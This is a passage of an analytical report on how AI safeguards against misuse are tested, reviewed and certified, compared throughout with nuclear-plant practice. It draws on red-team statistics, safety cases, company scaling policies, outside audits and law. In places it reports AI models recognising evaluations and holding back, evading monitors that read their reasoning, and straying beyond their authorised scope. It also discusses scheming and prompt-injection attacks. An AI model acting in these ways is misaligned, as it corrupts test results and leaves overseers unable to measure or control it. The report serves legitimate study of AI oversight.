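A filter can largely determine how capable a product appears. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, tested directly, scores far higher on skills such as exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's score shows that the filter works on those test questions, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do if the filter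 missed a request.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biology. An evaluation may examine a bare model, a complete system, a set of safeguards or the effect of AI on what people can do, and a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### How this differs from testing a pump

The simplest test is a benchmark, in which testers give the model a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful answers. In red-teaming, people or programs look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and change their approach as they go. The Frontier Model Forum considers this interaction key to the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks separately from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads.

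Testers also need to count harmless requests that the model refuses, since a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks.

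A safeguard against misuse has no single probability of failure on demand. The probability depends on who is attacking, how much time they have and what others have already discovered. An attacker whose request fails can try another and can learn from what other attackers publish, whereas a burst pipe places the same demand on a pump whether or not the pump passed its last test.

The formula λτ/2 doesn't fit either, because it assumes failures build up at a steady rate between tests. Software doesn't wear out, and its weaknesses are usually there from the start, like the undersized threads in the Browns Ferry valve, but do no harm until somebody finds them. If an attacker publishes a working method, a safeguard that nearly always held can start to fail nearly every time, even though the software hasn't changed. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so extra copies provide no redundancy.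 A filter that works differently from the model is closer to a second train, provided the same attack doesn't get past both.

A model may also recognise a test and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. The nearest nuclear equivalent is preconditioning, where a technician frees a sticky valve just before its timed test. The NRC can tell plants not to do that, but developers can't stop a model from recognising a test just by telling it not to.

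As with a pump, a failed test is often more conclusive than a passed one, because passing shows only that a model can cope with attacks people already know about. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has proposed a minimal standard that requires reasonable protection against a set of easily available jailbreaks. A model that fails this standard has inadequate safeguards, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several leading models do not meet it in the two areas it covers, cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones.

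Some failures matter much more than others. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets zero for capability. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

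### What a clean result is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change anyone's mind. The preprint comes from the research group of APIsec, a security firm, but it uses standard mathematics and its main calculations are correct.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind or 1 in 2,000, and its developer wants to know which. Testers run 520 prompts, the number in a well-known benchmark called AdvBench, and get no harmful answers. A model with the worse rate would produce this result about 59% of the time, and one with the better rate about 77% of the time. Dividing 59% by 77% gives the likelihood ratio:

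[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

The developer multiplies the odds of the worse rate by this ratio. If both rates seemed equally likely before the test, the clean result lowers the chance of the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

Clean results are much more informative about common failures. If the rates in question are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, then 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the worse rate, and 458 cut them tenfold. (The preprint's first version gave 457, which falls just short.) The number of clean prompts needed rises in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

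| Rates compared | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds must fall depends on how bad each mistake is, as in the earlier model of when to declare a safeguard failed. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely at first, the odds must fall a hundredfold. Developers can easily run 915 prompts. But a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 92,097, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. If the rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds.

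A test that produces no harmful answers still puts an upper limit on the harm rate. For 520 prompts, the usual zero-failure calculation gives a limit of 0.57% at 95% confidence. But a rate just under that limit would mean more than 5,000 harmful answers in a million such requests.

Kaur also argues, correctly, that when failures are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 520 prompts would produce about five harmful answers on average, and at 1 in 200, two or three. A single harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate by about seven to one, and a clean result favours it by about 14 to one. These odds concern only how often the model fails. If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, they have also shown that a user can get it from the model, and no number of clean results can refute that.

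### When the trials are not independent

These figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result would then cut the odds roughly in half instead of by a factor of 14. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate.

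Developers can also make a result hard to interpret by counting prompts when users care about answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2, in which testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. The company reported that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal for four prompts, or 1.2%. It did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful answers, so the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

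In red-teaming, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a red team would defeat a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall ninefold. If the weak safeguard failed on 1 benchmark prompt in 1,000 and the strong one on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the red team would defeat even the strong safeguard 85% of the time, the team's failure reduces the odds by only a third.

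The developer therefore has to know how often the red team succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable. Otherwise, a failed attack could mean either a strong safeguard or a weak red team. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable comparison models but almost never publish the red team's success rate against them.

Some published attacks can expose a weak model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, using prompts that contained malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such attacks are less useful for predicting whether a model that resists nearly all of them would resist an attack nobody has tried.

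Test prompts may also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

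### From red-team hours to a decision

A red team can also measure how long it takes to defeat a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases a hypothetical developer's safety case on such measurements. Several of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as linking test results to decisions about releasing a model.

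The attacker they have in mind is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The developer plots each red-teamer's successes against the time spent.
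3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, since that would interrupt the test, but a separate team estimates how much a ban would delay an attacker.
4. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk.
5. The developer releases the model only if the added risk is below a threshold.

The uplift model calculates the expected damage per year as

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

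where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded version. The difference is the added risk. Safeguards reduce it by slowing attackers down. If somebody would need 50 days to reach a certain chance of success with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 50, they reach that chance only after 100 days.

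Suppose there are ten attempts a year, everyone gives up after 100 days, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. If the chance of success is 1% without AI and 5% with an unprotected model, the expected damage is $100 million a year without AI and $500 million with the model. If safeguards double the time needed, 100 days of effort achieve what 50 would with an unprotected model. If that gives a 2% chance of success, the expected damage is $200 million a year. This is $100 million more than without AI, so a developer that accepts up to $150 million of added expected damage could release the model. If a red-teamer later finds a method that halves the extra time the safeguards add, 100 days of effort achieve what 67 would with an unprotected model. If that gives a 3% chance, the added expected damage rises to $200 million a year, which is above the developer's threshold.

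The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release. If the forecast risk rises towards the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. This grace period resembles a completion time in a reactor's licence. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that its length is arbitrary, but they tested it by simulating a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

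A threshold is less useful if the developer can decide afterwards what counts as crossing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines the related thresholds that companies set for dangerous capabilities. It reports that version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed the chemical and biological thresholds.

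### Where the safety case is weakest

Most inputs to the uplift model come from expert judgement. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers would persist, and they decide whether the model's simplifications err on the side of caution. The engineers who misjudged the height of the clay embankment could draw on experience with other embankments, but these experts have little or no record of large-scale attacks by novices using AI. In the example above, 30 attempts a year instead of ten would raise the added risk to $300 million and reverse the decision.

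Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than having none. That seems right for comparing two sets of safeguards or finding which estimate matters most. It is much harder to use the model to defend a release when its result is close to the threshold.

The safety case also assumes that red-teamers are more skilled, on average, than individual novices. The developer supports this assumption by hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them for successes and ensuring they own no shares in the company. But a novice doesn't need skill if somebody else has published a method. Continuing red-teaming partly addresses this problem, because red-teamers may search for or buy whatever attackers could. However, they may find such a method only after it has begun to circulate, and the developer then depends on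 the month it has to respond.

The simulation's three-month result assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This is doubtful, since a widely publicised method would probably attract more people. The one-month limit also doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their evidence that the developer will act within the month is the developer's own policy. Records of how quickly the developer had fixed earlier problems, or of the practice drills they suggest, would be more convincing.

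Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as it does with real users. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, and that a model was unlikely to have goals that led it to help novices cause harm. Even without such goals, a model could distort the result by refusing more often when prompts look like a test. Red-teamers would then take longer than real attackers to get past the safeguards, making the safeguards look stronger than they are.

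### The results for GPT-6.2

OpenAI reported signs of this problem in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakens another safeguard.

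Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in the first round of testing, both models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra did, and that OpenAI then adjusted which requests they refuse. Adjusting a model and testing it again is legitimate, like testing a diesel generator after a repair. But the new test should include attacks that the developer did not use to adjust the model, because the model may have learned to resist only the old ones.

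The card's clearest numbers measure the capability that the safeguards have to contain. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra managed to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks like these, an attacker who got past the safeguards would succeed about 1.7 times as often with the new Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, so safeguards that were only as strong as before would leave more risk. But in tests by an outside firm, Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

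OpenAI responded by tightening its default restrictions on cybersecurity help. Infobae reports that the company acknowledged the restrictions limit some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

The biological tests were harder to interpret. OpenAI's own tests found little overall change from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the new Astra recognised some of the tests and held back. The disagreement doesn't prove him right, since the evaluators may have measured different skills. If he is right, the problem affects more than the tests of safeguards, because a developer using the uplift model would also underestimate what the AI could do without safeguards, and therefore the risk from every successful attack.

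### GovAI's proposals for a common standard

Developers currently have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), a technical report that has not gone through formal peer review, makes seven recommendations:

- Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts.
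- Use a standard format to report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
- Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model, since one model may have different protections on different platforms.
- Specify how the required safeguards become stronger as the model's ability to help with biological misuse increases.
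- Report how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update its safeguards.
- Give vetted researchers access to more capable models for legitimate work.
- Add other oversight wherever those researchers face fewer restrictions.

The recommendation to report on each version separately would matter for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI planned to give a small approved group a version that would refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, and a test of the public version would provide little evidence about the safeguards on the approved group's version.

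Shared benchmarks would make companies easier to compare, but a clean result would still be limited in what it can prove about rare harms. Readers would also need to know the number of trials, how closely related the prompts were, and how often the red team succeeded against a vulnerable model. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

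GovAI notes that today's evaluations mostly examine safeguards in the model and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how evaluators could combine results for all of them into overall "safeguard levels". Combining the results is difficult because safeguards may not fail independently. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, monitoring misses 10%, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% would get past both. But if the requests that get past the filter are also hard for monitoring to detect, as many as 1% could get past both, ten times as many.

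## Who certifies AI safeguards, and against what standard

A nuclear plant's senior operator decides whether equipment is operable, but a regulator writes the licence and can challenge the decision. AI developers mostly write the standard as well as deciding whether they have met it. People use the word "certification" loosely for three kinds of decision about AI safeguards:

| Decision | Who makes it | If the safeguards fall short |
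|---|---|---|
| Developer's own decision | The company's executives | The company chooses whether to delay, restrict or release |
| Outside review | Independent assessors | The assessors can publish their objections, but the company still decides |
| Legal approval | A regulator, or a body it licenses | The company can't lawfully release the product |

Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires legal approval before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. Releases therefore depend on the developer's decision and sometimes on an outside review.

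### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

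The policy doesn't define "strong", and it acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The nuclear standard of reasonable assurance is not numerical either, but operators apply it to a function that the licensing basis specifies, such as delivering 500 gallons of water a minute.

"Significantly more likely" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose the chance of a biological attack by a small team is 1 in 1,000 a year without the model and 1.3 in 1,000 with it. One reader could call the increase significant because it is a 30% rise, while another could dismiss it because it adds only 3 in 10,000. The misuse safety case described earlier at least requires the developer to choose a threshold in advance.

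Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Both must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

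Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses its conclusions in words, so two readers could both believe they agree with it while estimating very different risks. It describes undetected severe, pervasive misalignment in a model as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such a model as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance of an unmitigated problem at 0.3%. Another who takes them to mean 5% and 55% would put it at about 2.3%, more than seven times as high.

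Anthropic also grades its own progress on safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal red team that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards through its bug bounty programme. The company declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. This comparison is a useful check on the red team's strength, and developers seldom publish such checks. But a better red team finds more weaknesses, so meeting the goal doesn't show that the filters have improved.

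### A threshold that moved

The policy treats a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. For the second condition, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9), because two years of growth fit into one. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

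Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. The company explains, sensibly, that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic needed only its own board's approval for the change, after consulting the trust, whereas a nuclear plant would need the NRC's approval to redefine a limit in its technical specifications.

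The burden of proof has changed too. From October 2024, the policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The policy now requires a determination that the threshold has been met. On a literal reading, doubtful cases that once counted against release are now treated as not crossing the threshold.

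### The promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped this promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

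Anthropic's argument is that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
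- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety. The delay lasts until its own safeguards match theirs.

Neither promise applies in the realistic case where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can still pause in any situation, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

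GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the new policy depends on trust, since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. GovAI is right that a promise nobody will keep gives false assurance. But a standard can't serve as a minimum if it lapses when a competitor ignores it; a nuclear reactor's limiting conditions, for example, still apply when another plant violates its own.

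Anthropic has also relaxed a requirement after missing it. A review of the policy's first year found that the company had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. At a nuclear plant, the three-day delay would have fallen within the usual 25% allowance, but doubling the interval would have required a licence amendment or an approved risk-based method.

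### Releases that companies held back

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

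"Sufficiently minimize" is no more precise than "strong argument", but a company can still halt a release under a vague standard. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

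OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. To judge whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, an outsider would need to know which tests GPT-6.1 failed, how badly, and what result would have passed. An NRC inspector judging a pump could look up the required flow.

Anthropic announced delays on 30 November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays costly. The delays are evidence that developers sometimes act on bad results even when it hurts them commercially, but they don't show how many models with similar results developers released anyway.

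### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published two outside assessments of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data, which Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

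In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it omitted the possibility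 that the factor was above two, which was the most important uncertainty with an estimate so close to the threshold.

METR later estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's comparison differs somewhat from the one in Anthropic's policy, but the range extends well below and well above two. This evidence would be insufficient whether Anthropic had to prove that it was below the threshold or METR had to prove that Anthropic was above it.

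Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve the Risk Reports. Even with the redactions, the public can now rely on METR's reading of the evidence as well as Anthropic's.

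Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that stop readers from judging the risk themselves. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see nearly all of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the report and its redactions but can't block a release.

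The weak point is that the requirement for a review depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether its model is highly capable, which is the judgment that most needs reviewing. The NRC had a similar problem at Davis-Besse when it thought it needed proof of a leak before it could order the inspection that would find one. Anthropic's policy partly remedies this by letting the trust request a review at any time.

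The trigger may since have been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a claim that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording of its stock market filing from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. If this second-hand account is right, outside review is now compulsory for any heavily redacted report that covers such a model.

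### Reviewing a safety case from outside

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
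2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the first premise. DeepMind had supported it partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

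Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The outage was an accident, so it doesn't show that a scheming model could cause such a failure at will. But it does show that ordinary oversight doesn't always prevent severe harm, and a model might need little stealth if its sabotage looked like a routine mistake.

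The reviewers had to supply a definition because DeepMind's paper gave none. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't explain which changes would make the case invalid, although it was working to improve some of the abilities it had described as missing in the case.

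It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. If no decision depended on the argument, finding a flaw in it would not affect deployment. The reviewers still praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, which made their criticism possible. Their work took six people about a day a week for three months, or four person-months. A full-time team of four could do the same amount of work within the 30 days that Anthropic gives its reviewers.

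### Is a clean test enough?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. The three work on safety assurance and law at the University of York. In older industries, engineers build a safety case from the start of design and keep revising it until the system is retired. The three argue that AI developers usually write one after training a model, and that it amounts to saying the developers tested the model and couldn't find a problem. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

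This criticism is strong because passing tests is weak evidence about rare failures. A developer needs other evidence, and the design process is an obvious source. The Browns Ferry valve passed its stroke tests for years despite a manufacturing defect that better quality control might have caught in the 1960s.

The best reply to Feakins and colleagues is that AI developers can't yet predict a trained model's behaviour from its design as well as engineers can predict the strength of a wing, so they have to rely more on tests. That is a good reason to accept less design evidence, but not to ignore what exists. A developer can document which dangerous material it removed from the training data and whether the removal worked. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI safety researchers discuss earlier stages of development, though briefly. The misuse safety case partly answers the objection,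 since it includes a red team that keeps working after release.

They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision somebody has already made. An outside reviewer can help prevent this, but only if the review comes early enough to change the decision.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two reviews can both be "independent" and deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

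- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
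- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels describe how far readers can trust an audit's findings. Unlike the safety integrity levels used in process plants, they don't rate the safeguards themselves, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

METR had the kind of access to Anthropic that AAL-2 calls for, but it examined only one area of risk. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, along with how the company makes decisions. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true.

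Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may go easy on them. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, limit moves between auditing and industry jobs, and stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one does for the accountants who audit US public companies. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the idea. But their case against letting companies check their own work doesn't depend on that interest, and the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report supports their case.

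### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

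None of this amounts to certification before release, because the developer does the evaluation and the regulator may object later. Under a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, developers define in advance the level of systemic risk they will accept. That goes further than a "strong argument", but the developer still chooses the level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes a developer's commitments enforceable but doesn't set a minimum standard for them. Anthropic says it handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

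Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the certifiers. SB 813 proposed that the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

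Scripps News reports that Anthropic and other companies signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 to regulate themselves. The agreement calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

According to WPXI, Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Developers would then need full legal approval and would bear the burden of proof. The proposal also fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its own promise to pause, since a rule that binds every developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

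### Learned components in machines

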